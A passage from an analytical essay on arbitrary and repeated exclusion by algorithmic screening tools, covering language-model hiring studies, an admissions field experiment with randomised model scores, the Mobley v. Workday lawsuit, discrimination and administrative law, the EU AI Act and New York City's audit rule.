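Researchers disagree about whether correlated mistakes mean that the models are too alike, because some questions are hard for everyone. Jo and colleagues, who include one of Kim's co-authors, reanalysed the same two collections of exam questions, this time letting questions differ in difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. They still found signs of dependence in the larger collection, where the models fell into two groups that matched who had built them rather than which subjects they were good at. For the smaller collection, they could not tell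 whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to work.

The dispute matters less to an applicant than to a statistician. If 20 different models all underrate a resume with an unusual career history, the applicant gets no interview, whether the cause is shared training data or a resume that is inherently hard to judge. The cause does affect the remedy, because a wider choice of models helps only if some model would judge the resume correctly.

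More recent evidence comes from a different task, estimating quantities by rough reasoning. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on it. Separate answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the question. But the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that extreme values affect less. If hiring models behave similarly, the random variation in an applicant's result changes with every run, but the larger and steadier part of the error recurs even at employers that use a different model.

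### Ten models choose between two applicants

Kim and colleagues used real people's resumes, so it is hard to say why a model rejected any particular one. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) used invented applicants so that they could change one fact at a time.

The study used ten invented vacancies for each of 76 occupations, with two applicants per vacancy. Both applicants' job titles, degrees and skills came from the same distributions, so neither had an advantage on average. One applicant appeared under eight identities, which varied the name to signal race and gender and the graduation year to signal an age under 35 or over 45. Ten open models from ten companies chose whom to interview, 20 times for each identity, with the order of the two applicants reversed half the time.

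Bone and colleagues count an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her in fewer than half of the runs. If each model's preference were a coin toss, this would happen to about 1 per cent of applicants. If the models agreed perfectly, it would happen to about half, because one applicant in each pair always loses.

The researchers tested two versions of every model. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a post-trained model has had further training to follow instructions and give useful answers. Base models excluded 5.6 per cent of applicants and post-trained models 17.3 per cent.

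Much of that increase may reflect better judgement. The match between applicant and vacancy explained 9.3 per cent of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5 per cent in the post-trained models'. If ten models all learn to recognise the stronger candidate, all ten will reject the weaker one. But most of the variation remained unexplained, so the models may also have agreed for reasons that have little to do with the job.

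The effect of age is easier to interpret. Post-trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of the older applicants and 14.5 per cent of the younger ones, although only their graduation years differed. About 6 in every 100 older applicants, then, were excluded but would have had a chance with at least a couple of the models if they had listed a later graduation year. Across the eight identities, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent for post-trained models and from 2.9 to 8.3 per cent for base models.

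A consistent preference for younger people is a bias, not an arbitrary output, but it shows that a fact unrelated to ability can cause the same person to lose interviews across models from ten companies. A lasting accidental flaw in a resume, such as a garbled layout, might do the same, but Bone and colleagues did not test one.

The exclusion rate changed a lot when the researchers varied the callback threshold and the number of models that had to agree. Post-trained models still excluded more people than base models whenever more than half of the models had to agree and the callback threshold was 0.5 or lower.

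When the researchers instead asked each model to rate a single applicant from 1 to 10, post-trained models excluded between 47 and 55 per cent of each group, and base models excluded less than 1 per cent. Ten models can all give most applicants a low rating, whereas a comparison between applicants always produces a winner. The 17.3 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many real people such models would shut out. The finding that the models treat older applicants worse is better supported, since it appeared with both questions.

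The profiles were also short, with a job title, a degree, a school and a few skills. The models had between 14 and 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. An employer that buys access to a larger commercial model may get different results. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more mistakes, which suggests that larger models would not necessarily agree less.

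### Between independent screeners and a single one

The table shows each observed rate next to two simple calculations, one for screeners that decide independently and one for a single shared screener.

| Who does the screening | Independent screeners | Observed | One shared screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics models, four positions | 3% | 10% | 42% |
| Pymetrics models, ten positions | 0.02% | 4% | 42% |
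| Various employers, ten fictitious applications (Kline and colleagues) | 6.4% | 3.2% | 76% |
| Random language models, 20 firms (Kim and colleagues) | 0.3% | 20% | 75% |
| Post-trained language models, at least nine of ten reject (Bone and colleagues) | 1% | 17.3% | 50% |

Except in the experiment with fictitious applicants, repeated rejection is much more common in these studies than it would be with independent screeners. In all of them, it is far less common than in the earlier example, where ten employers all use one model and half of the borderline applicants get no interview.

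The pymetrics records are the only evidence in the table about real people and software that employers actually used. They show that thousands of people were rejected for every position they applied for, more than would be expected if the outcomes were independent. They can't show that the rejections were undeserved, because nobody knows how the rejected people would have done in the jobs. The language-model experiments can isolate a cause, as changing the graduation year did, but no employer acted on the models' choices, so the experiments show what could happen if employers adopted such models widely.

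All of this evidence comes from hiring, where an applicant can at least try another employer. The table's last column applies to a patient or student whose institution keeps reusing one model.

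## A field experiment on whether human reviewers pass arbitrary scores on

The researchers who studied the pymetrics records could not see what recruiters did with the software's recommendations. Many organisations leave the final decision to a person, who may notice that a score does not fit the case and disregard it, or go along with it.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this on real decisions at a highly selective American university. The university had made standardised test scores optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, while applications kept rising. To help admissions officers divide their time, it introduced a model that estimates, from past decisions, how likely the university is to admit an applicant. The software sorts applicants by this estimate into ten equal groups (deciles) and displays a number from 1 (least likely)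 to 10 beside each file.

### Two models and a random draw

Lee and colleagues built two models with the same method and the same information about each applicant, including grades, courses, essays, activities and family background. They trained Model 1 on one year of the university's decisions and Model 2 on two years. On past applicants not used to train either model, Model 1 ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 86.9 per cent of the time, and Model 2 87.8 per cent.

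Both models then scored the 19,545 people who applied in the regular round of 2022, and the two scores fell in different deciles for 73.2 per cent of applicants. Nearly half of these differences were of one decile, but about 4,000 applicants, a fifth of the total, got scores at least three deciles apart. The officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random for each applicant, and did not know which model it came from.

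Researchers could test this more directly by lowering some applicants' scores and seeing whether officers rejected more of them, but knowingly putting those applicants at a disadvantage would be unethical. Randomising between two defensible models avoids this problem because nobody gets a score from a model known to be worse. A university that used only one of the models would also have given about half of the applicants the models disagreed on the lower of their two scores, without finding out.

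This argument depends on the models being equally defensible, but Model 2 was slightly more accurate in both of the researchers' comparisons. They reply that Model 2's older data might have made it less reliable in the new year, so nobody could tell in advance which model to prefer. They also concede that the design had real consequences for applicants who received the lower score.

### What the higher score was worth

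Under both models, the university admitted applicants with higher scores at higher rates. This does not show that officers followed the scores, because the models had learned to predict officers' decisions from the same files. Scores and decisions would match to some extent even if no officer looked at the scores.

To isolate the effect of the number itself, Lee and colleagues define algorithmic sensitivity as the average change in the chance of a favourable decision when the decision-maker sees the more favourable of two predictions about the same person:

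AS = average of [*Y*ᵢ(*H*ᵢ) − *Y*ᵢ(*L*ᵢ)] over all applicants *i* whose two scores differ

Here *H*ᵢ is the applicant's higher score, *L*ᵢ is the lower one, and *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the university admits her after officers see that score and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Model 1 puts an applicant in decile 8 and Model 2 puts her in decile 5. The university decides on her only once, so nobody can observe what it would have done with the other score. But officers see, at random, the higher score for about half of the applicants with conflicting scores and the lower score for the rest, so the two halves are alike in other respects. If the university admitted 40 per cent of the first half and 30 per cent of the second, algorithmic sensitivity would be 10 percentage points.

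The actual difference was 0.42 points, with a standard error of 0.33. Among the 14,305 applicants with conflicting scores, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of those whose higher score the officers saw and 4.0 per cent of those whose lower score they saw. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or about −0.2 to +1.1 points

The interval includes zero, so the higher score may have made no difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw, and that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But one point is a large effect when the admission rate is 4 per cent. At the top of the interval, the higher score would raise an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter, from 4.0 to 5.1 per cent. The central estimate is an increase of about a tenth, which would be a net difference of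 some 60 people among the 14,305. The top of the interval would be a difference of about 150. The university admitted roughly 1,060 people in this round.

The average could also hide effects that cancel out, if some officers followed the score and others reacted against it. Most of these applicants would probably have been rejected with either score, which leaves little room for the score to affect the decision.

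### Small and large disagreements

If officers relied on the score, a three-decile difference between the models' scores should affect admissions more than a one-decile difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that the effect did not grow in this way, because the few statistically significant results in their breakdown by size of difference point in different directions. However, the signs appear to be reversed in half of that breakdown. For applicants whom Model 1 scored three deciles higher than Model 2, the paper reports an admission rate of 5.3 per cent when officers saw Model 1's score and 1.6 per cent when they saw Model 2's. The rate was 3.7 percentage points higher with the higher score, but the paper lists this as a fall of 3.7. The same reversal occurs at every size of difference where Model 1 gave the higher score, but not in the overall estimate of 0.42.

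The table shows the effects recalculated from the published admission rates.

| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% | −0.5 |
| 2 deciles | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% | +1.2 |
| 3 deciles | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% | +2.4 |
| 4 deciles | 1,156 | 3.3% | 3.7% | +0.4 |
| 5 or 6 deciles | 626 | 3.8% | 0.9% | −2.9 |

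The pattern is still uneven. The reversal in the last row rests on only 15 admissions and may well be due to chance. Across all gaps of two to six deciles, the university admitted 4.2 per cent of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 3.1 per cent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 1.1 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.4. This is weak evidence of an effect, because anyone who divides up results after seeing them can usually find a group that stands out. Even so, the experiment is less reassuring about large disagreements than about small ones.

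It also provides little evidence about the strongest applicants, who are the most likely to lose a place. Lee and colleagues report an average effect of −0.5 points for people whom at least one model had put in decile 9 or 10, but their published admission rates imply +0.5, with a margin of error of about two points either way. The university admitted between 9 and 10 per cent of this group, so the higher score may have helped them substantially or not at all.

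### What may have protected applicants

Several features of the process may explain why the scores had so little effect on average. The university set no cut-off, so no score could admit or reject anyone by itself. Officers received a rough number from 1 to 10 to guide their attention, not a recommendation to admit or reject. They also had the essays, the recommendation letters and an understanding of the university's priorities, some of which the models lacked. An earlier study of the same university, *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (2024), by Lee, Harvey and colleagues, reports that two people review every application, first a seasonal reader and then a member of the admissions staff.

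Lee, Alvero and colleagues did not vary any of these features, so they cannot tell which of them mattered. They also cannot tell whether officers gave the score little weight, or gave it real weight but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. The second possibility would give less protection to an applicant with a 5 from one model and an 8 from the other.

A score can also affect an applicant by changing the order in which officers read files. Lee, Harvey and colleagues learned from the admissions office that officers add good candidates to the class as they read, so the class may be full before they reach an equally good file near the bottom of the pile. If officers read files in order of the displayed score, the estimate of 0.42 points already includes this effect.

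Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. The workers could also consult the underlying records, which the fault had not affected, and most had learned the job before the tool arrived.

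Workers were less successful with the highest scores, which they could override only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66 per cent of the reports the software flagged in this way, and 57 per cent of those it had flagged by mistake. The comparison with the admissions officers is also imperfect, because a careful worker can find something in the records that contradicts a wrong score. When two equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, her file may contain nothing to show that either score is wrong.

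### Reviewers who follow a recommendation

In other settings, reviewers follow the machine much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to screen resumes for 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants to interview. Two white applicants and two Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants were qualified, with resumes matched for quality, and the fifth applicant was plainly unqualified. Choosing three qualified applicants therefore meant favouring one group, and without AI recommendations participants favoured each group about equally often.

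The researchers then showed participants made-up recommendations that favoured one group. When the recommendations for well-paid jobs all favoured one group, participants also favoured it about 90 per cent of the time. When the recommendations favoured white applicants in about 74 per cent of cases, participants favoured them in 75 per cent. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

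These recommendations were biased rather than arbitrary, but the result matters for arbitrary ones too. Participants chose between equally good applicants, as a recruiter does near a cut-off, where a recommendation may decide the choice whatever its origin. The participants were not professional recruiters, no one's job depended on their choices, and they had about a minute per qualified resume. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, notes that a score can anchor a reviewer's judgement. It calls for experiments that compare people working alone with people who see a prediction, with or without the reasons for it.

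Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions by judges in Kentucky, who had long received a risk score for each defendant. The score ran from 0 to 24, and the state classed 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high (Minneapolis Fed). In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. The scores did not change, but the new recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

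Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* supports the idea that incentives matter, since it found that judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before re-election. In Kentucky, the difference between 13 and 14 points could change the recommendation a judge saw, and two equally accurate formulas could easily disagree by that much. The admissions officers saw a score without a recommendation, which may be one reason their decisions depended on it so little.

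Accidental errors can also affect criminal sentences. In Maryland, court staff calculated recommended sentences on worksheets, and a tenth of the recommendations contained mistakes. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011) used these mistakes to measure how much judges followed the recommendations. Wrong recommendations influenced sentences most for rarer crimes with more complicated rules. For property crimes, which judges see constantly, Bushway and colleagues found no evidence of an effect. This fits the admissions result, because the admissions officers were experienced and read similar files every year.

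Reviewers who ignore a score do not necessarily decide better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Even if a reader disregards an arbitrary score, the applicant's result still depends on which reader she gets.

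### When a low score means that nobody reads the file

Human judgement can correct a score only if someone looks at the case. A 2024 survey cited by Wilson and colleagues found that 21 per cent of companies reject applicants without any human review, and a "do not recommend" from pymetrics probably had the same effect for most applicants. Other systems reduce human review without removing it. Until 2020, the University of Texas at Austin used software called GRADE to sort applications for graduate study. Reviewers were meant to check applicants with very high or very low scores quickly and spend most of their time on those in the middle.

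The study by Lee, Harvey and colleagues indicates how much could depend on the model if the university in the experiment read only the files the model ranked highest. They trained 1,000 versions of the university's ranking model on different samples of past applications and recorded which of 15,540 later applicants each version put in the top fifth, the group that officers want to read first. They called an applicant's result consistent if about 97.5 per cent of the versions agreed, and arbitrary otherwise. By that demanding standard, 9 per cent of applicants were consistently in the top fifth, 60 per cent were consistently outside it, and 31 per cent had arbitrary results. More than half of the places in any one version's top fifth therefore went to people whom more than about 2.5 per cent of the versions left out.

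In 2023, the US Supreme Court banned colleges from considering race in admissions, so the researchers repeated the test after removing 12 facts about race and ethnicity from the records. The share of applicants with arbitrary results rose from 31 to 42 per cent, and the share consistently in the top fifth fell from 9 to 5 per cent. Results became more arbitrary for most applicants, particularly those outside the under-represented minorities. The change also cut the proportion of under-represented minority applicants in the top fifth from 53 to 20 per cent, while average test scores in the top fifth barely rose.

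Part of the increase may be temporary. The models learned from decisions officers made when they could still consider race, and without that information they had to predict the same decisions from weaker predictors. Models trained on decisions made since the ruling might agree more often. But until a university has several years of such decisions, it has to rank applicants with a model that learned from the old ones. In the meantime, a legally required change unrelated to any applicant's merits can leave more applicants with a place in the reading order that depends on which records the developers happened to sample.

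## Case reports and lawsuits

A lawsuit examines one person's rejections in detail, whereas the studies so far count rejections across thousands of people. Both sides in a lawsuit also have to state what they think caused the rejections. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells recruitment software to employers. He says he has applied for more than 100 positions since 2017 at companies that use its screening features, and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

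The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes four more people over 40 who have joined his lawsuit. They say they submitted hundreds of applications through Workday, almost all unsuccessful. Each also reports being rejected automatically for at least one job whose requirements they met. No court has yet decided whether the accusations are true.

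### What the software does with an application

An employer that uses Workday collects applications through a Workday platform on its own website and can switch on features that assess the applicants. One of these, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job advertisement and the applicant's resume, compares them and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

Mobley also alleges that a feature called Workday Assessment Connector learns which kinds of candidate an employer disfavours and then recommends fewer of them. He further alleges that it uses pymetrics, the games-based screener whose records Bommasani and colleagues analysed, and that its models learn only from the employer's current employees. Workday's lawyers told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' tools, but they offered no evidence for this.

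The court describes Mobley's complaint as one about bias. To show that his results were arbitrary, he would need evidence that an equally good version of the software would have recommended him, and there is none in the order. His case therefore does not support the first link, from an irrelevant choice to a different output. The automated rejections of the other four might be plain errors, though someone who meets a job's requirements can still be weaker than the other applicants.

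A misread resume could have hurt him at every employer that used Candidate Skills Match, since the same program would probably misread it each time. Nobody has shown that this happened to him.

The parties mainly dispute the second link, from output to decision. Workday argues that its customers can use or ignore its AI features and that the software does not recommend anyone or screen anyone out. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case, replied that Mobley doesn't need to prove that the software rejected people by itself. His theory is that it takes part in the decision, for instance by sending an employer a "low" match.

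She made an exception for criteria that the employer alone had chosen. If an employer told Workday's software to sort applicants by age, Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet program. She also left open whether a match of "good" or "fair" counts as refusing to recommend someone. We don't know how much weight recruiters gave these labels. They may have given them very little, like the admissions officers, or a great deal, like the online participants who followed the recommendations they saw.

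### Where the case stands in December 2026

Lin refused to dismiss the case in 2024. On 16 May 2025 she allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age claim in a collective action, which people must sign up to join. The action covers applicants aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that time, so the invitation might reach hundreds of millions of people.

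*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin let the applicants add claims under California law, even for people and jobs in other states. She also let them argue that the software screens out people with disabilities by using indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history. Workday says the lawsuit's claims are false and that its technology looks only at qualifications.

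The applicants then asked to sue as a class, which can cover people who have not signed up. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and also asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. If she does, its members would have to pursue their claims one by one. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

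Workday makes two arguments in its filings that matter beyond this case. The first is that there is no single system to judge. The three features now in dispute came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If that is right, a bad result at one employer is weaker evidence about what happens at another. Bommasani and colleagues could test how far results repeat from one client to another because one company held the records of all its clients. The court has to work that out from the evidence each side can obtain.

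Workday also argues that the AI made no difference. Its lawyers went through the applicants' sworn statements and sorted the employers into 112 that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. The applicants reported the same results from both groups, either a rejection or no reply.

This weakens the idea that Workday's AI explains most of their rejections, because most of the employers weren't using it, but it doesn't rule out harm from the features. Suppose the applicants sent one application to each employer and none succeeded. Their usual chance of success was probably below 0.6 per cent per application, since at that rate they would fail at all 500 employers not using the AI only about 5 per cent of the time. At 0.6 per cent, they could expect 0.7 successes from the 112 employers using the AI if it had no effect, and would get none about half the time. They would also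 get none if the AI rejected every application, so the lack of successes there is consistent with either explanation.

Workday points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data from Workday and its customers did not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday tests its software for bias, but Law360 reports that a federal judge let the company withhold the results under attorney-client privilege.

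### How unusual a hundred rejections are

The strength of Mobley's record as evidence of a common cause depends on how often a similar applicant would succeed without one. If each application has an independent 5 per cent chance of leading to a job, the probability that 100 applications all fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. With a 3 per cent chance the figure is 5 per cent, and with a 1 per cent chance it is 37 per cent. A 1 per cent chance is not unusual for jobs that attract hundreds of applicants.

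If an applicant's normal chance of success is 4 per cent per application and a flawed screener halves it to 2 per cent at every employer, the probability of 100 failures in 100 applications rises from 1.7 to 13 per cent. An affected applicant is therefore about eight times as likely to have this record as an unaffected one. But if the screener affects only one applicant in ten, slightly more than half of the people with this record are unaffected.

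The number of applicants also matters. If a million people each made 100 applications with a 5 per cent chance of success, about 5,900 of them would fail every time through bad luck alone, and they would have the most reason to look for a lawyer. Mobley's record fits the third link, repeated exclusion of one person, but nobody can tell how much of that exclusion a shared screener caused without knowing how similar people fared elsewhere.

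### Why the law asks about groups

Discrimination law avoids this problem by comparing groups. In the federal courts that cover California, an applicant who alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others whatever its purpose, must identify the practice and prove that it caused a significant adverse effect on a protected group. Mobley can try to do this with statistics about people over 40, so he doesn't have to show what would have happened to him under fairer software.

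He can ask for an order that Workday change its practice without showing that he was qualified. The harm the law recognises is having to compete on unequal terms, and Lin held that applicants can suffer it whether or not they would have got the job. Their qualifications may matter later if they ask for money.

The insurance clerk whose interview depended on a random seed can't use any of this. Suppose her employer's seed denied interviews to ten women and ten men whom another seed would have selected, and gave them to ten other women and ten other men. The interview rates for women and men would be the same under either seed, so she would fail at the first step. She and the other 19 people who lost interviews have nothing in common except that another seed would have selected them, and the law doesn't protect a group of that kind.

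The law therefore treats a consistent fault more severely than an erratic one. People with disabilities can challenge a model that always marks down career gaps, as the June ruling shows. If a model marks down a different tenth of applicants each time its maker retrains it, the people it harms have no similar claim, even though the reason for their rejection is worse.

Recent changes to discrimination rules do not cover her case, because they assume that the person complaining belongs to a group that the employer treated worse. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact when they enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports, though private applicants such as Mobley can still rely on it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes a Connecticut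 law that since October 2026 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### When unpredictability itself falls on one group

The clerk might have a claim if arbitrary results were more common among women. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) make this argument under Canadian law in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, using hiring as their example.

They first tested whether arbitrariness falls unevenly. They took 2,779 job applications to Canadian companies from a survey of software developers and built sets of 20 models to predict which applications had succeeded. For some sets they changed only the random seed. For others they changed the facts about each applicant, or settings such as how fast the model learned, or all of these at once. They then measured how often the models in each set agreed about a person. People's results looked steadier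 when only the seed changed than when the other choices varied too. Applicants recorded as female in the data got less consistent predictions than the rest.

Canadian courts apply the Moore test, named after a 2012 Supreme Court case, to discrimination claims. The claimant must show that she has a characteristic the law protects, that she suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in it. If she does, the employer has to justify its practice.

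Ganesh and colleagues apply the test to an invented employer in Ontario. Its developers have built two models with the same accuracy and group fairness. Both recommend the same candidates from the majority but different candidates from an ethnic minority, and the employer knows this when it picks one. A rejected candidate from the minority sues. She has no case based on selection rates, since her group does equally well under both models.

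Ganesh and colleagues argue that the adverse impact is the loss of predictability. A majority candidate can work out which jobs are worth applying for and what would improve her chances, because any good model would judge her in much the same way. A minority candidate can't, and she might follow advice to get more experience only to find that the updated model selects for a further degree instead. The Supreme Court's definition of discrimination includes burdens that fall on one group and not on others, and the researchers count this uncertainty as such a burden.

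The weakest step in Ganesh and colleagues' argument is treating uncertainty as a disadvantage in its own right. A minority candidate who would lose under one model may win under the other, and they accept that the expected result can be the same for both groups. A court might reply that neither group is worse off on average. They answer that people have to plan before they know the result, so uncertainty burdens them even if the average is fair. This is more convincing for someone who sends out many applications over several years than for someone who applies once.

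Their evidence also doesn't fully match the example. The experiment compared applicants by perceived gender, on a single hiring dataset, while the invented lawsuit is about ethnicity. Other studies they cite have found that model outputs are more arbitrary for some groups than for others, but a claimant would need to show this for her own group and her own employer's models. In their example the employer has told the candidate about the second model, which makes her case much easier than any real one would be. They note that they have no real cases to draw on.

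Even if courts accepted the argument, it would protect only people whose group is affected more than others. Ganesh and colleagues then consider a sector where every employer uses the same model, which treats all groups equally. Some candidates will be rejected by every employer, although another model would have accepted them. Ganesh and colleagues call this deeply unfair but conclude that it isn't discrimination, because the exclusion isn't connected to a protected characteristic.

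Employers can also adjust a shared model to their own needs before using it. These changes may remove a bias at one employer and introduce one at another, so proving discrimination at one does not prove it at the other. Workday is now making a similar argument against the applicants suing it.

Ganesh and colleagues suggest competition law as another route, since it already deals with dominant products. They discuss a proposal to stop developers from being the sole owners of their training data, which would help smaller companies build rival models. But models trained on the same data may reject the same people. Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies share mistakes, which suggests that this objection is serious. Competition law would let regulators act on the market, but a rejected candidate would still have no claim of her own.

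### Public bodies and private employers

A private employer in the United States can generally reject an applicant for any reason or none, as long as it doesn't break a specific law. Government bodies have to meet a higher standard. A federal court can set aside a federal agency's decision that it finds "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", and states have similar rules for many of their own agencies. A person who gets a bad result from a public benefits office may therefore be able to challenge it as arbitrary, which a rejected applicant for a private job generally can't do.

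The standard may still help her less than its wording suggests, because courts use "arbitrary" in the older sense of lacking a good reason. A judge asks whether the agency considered the right things and can explain its choice, and accepts that several choices may be reasonable. Suppose an agency picks one of two equally accurate models, and the other would have approved her claim. Researchers would call her result arbitrary because nobody had reason to reject either model. For the same reason, the agency can defend its choice on accuracy, and she can't show that the other model was better.

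Her better argument is that the agency never tested whether retraining the model would change its scores. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that an agency acts arbitrarily if it entirely fails to consider an important aspect of a problem. An agency might fail that standard if it cut off support from people just below a threshold without running such a test. The argument gets stronger as these tests become cheaper and better known.

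Whether an institution is public or private matters most when there is only one decision-maker. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of immigration, where a country deliberately has a single system and applicants cannot try elsewhere. Patients and pupils often cannot either. Their ability to challenge an arbitrary score then depends partly on who runs the institution, since a public hospital may have to explain its rule to a court when a private one may not.

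### Rules that apply before anyone complains

Some laws require testing in advance. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists systems used in employment and education as high-risk and places duties on the companies that build them and the organisations that use them. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act and postponed them.

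The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that those uses include employment and education. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Commission asked for the standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They did not publish the first standard, on how companies should manage quality, until October 2026.

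As published in 2024, the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects" over its lifetime. A developer could satisfy this with a model that is always 85 per cent accurate, even if each update is wrong about a different 15 per cent of people. Regulators could be stricter about a system that gives the same applicant different answers on the same day, since that looks like a lack of robustness. How they apply the requirement may depend largely on standards that are still to come.

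The Act also gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This would help an applicant who suspects that an employer misread her resume, but she would not learn from it that a second model had disagreed, because the employer need not have built one.

New York City has a narrower rule already in force, Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool within the year before they use it, and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Employers that break the law face fines of up to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, according to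 Mills.

Under the city's rules, an employer may rely on an audit that combines several employers' records if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool before. Suppose two employers use the same tool and each has 100 white and 100 Black applicants. The tool selects 50 white applicants at each employer, but 30 Black applicants at the first and 60 at the second.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate divided by white rate |
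|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Second employer | 50% | 60% | 1.20 |
| Both together | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |

The combined ratio of 0.90 is above the regulators' four-fifths threshold, so the first employer could publish that reassuring figure even though its own ratio is 0.60. Pooled figures hid similar gaps in the pymetrics records.

The law has other gaps that bear on Mobley's case. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. It also measures one version of a tool once, so it can't reveal arbitrary results. To detect them, a city would have to ask auditors to score the same people with several versions, or several times, and report how many got different answers.

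### Who ends up in a case report

Applicants who come to public notice after a long run of rejections are unusual in having kept applying, kept records, suspected the software and found a lawyer. Someone who loses one interview because of a random seed sees an ordinary rejection email. Reuters reported in its June article on Workday that there had been little litigation over hiring software, which experts attributed partly to applicants not knowing when employers use it. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that few people know that developers choose between models. Lawsuits are therefore likely to over-represent steady, visible patterns of rejection and miss arbitrary ones, so their scarcity is weak evidence that arbitrary exclusion is rare.

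Case files also almost never include the result a person would have had under another model. Usually only the developer could produce it, by retraining the model on the original data and scoring the person again. Ganesh and colleagues note that this can be too expensive for large models, such as those the recruitment company HireVue uses to assess video interviews. They point to a cheaper method that randomly switches off parts of one trained network and records how much its answers change, but this only imitates retraining, so an opponent could dispute it more easily.

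Part of the comparison may be possible in Mobley's case. Workday's lawyers told the court that, if its customers agree, the company can identify the score that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. A court could then see which employers received a "low" match for him and which received a "good" one, for similar jobs and the same resume. The comparison would also need the label that an equally accurate version of the feature would have given him, and neither side appears to have produced one.

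## Moral arguments about arbitrary and repeated exclusion

The insurance clerk has no legal claim against the employer that denied her an interview because of a random seed, but the employer may still have wronged her. Philosophers have discussed such cases mostly in relation to employers and lenders. They disagree mainly about what changes when one employer after another rejects the same person.

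### One arbitrary rejection

Creel and Hellman ask what a rejected applicant could mean by calling a decision arbitrary, and whether such a decision would wrong her.

A rejected applicant who calls a decision arbitrary might mean that she couldn't have predicted it. People need to plan their lives, but Creel and Hellman doubt that this gives applicants a right to predictable employers. Suppose an employer advertises certain qualifications, interviews three people who have them, realises that it misunderstood the job and hires someone with different ones. It doesn't seem to have wronged the three. If an advertisement does bind an employer, the employer wrongs applicants by breaking a commitment, not by being unpredictable.

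A person who calls a software decision arbitrary might mean that no rule governed it. Software follows rules, so this is seldom true. The rule may be too complicated for her to understand, but Creel and Hellman think explanations matter for other reasons. An explanation can expose racial bias, let her correct a false record or tell her what to improve.

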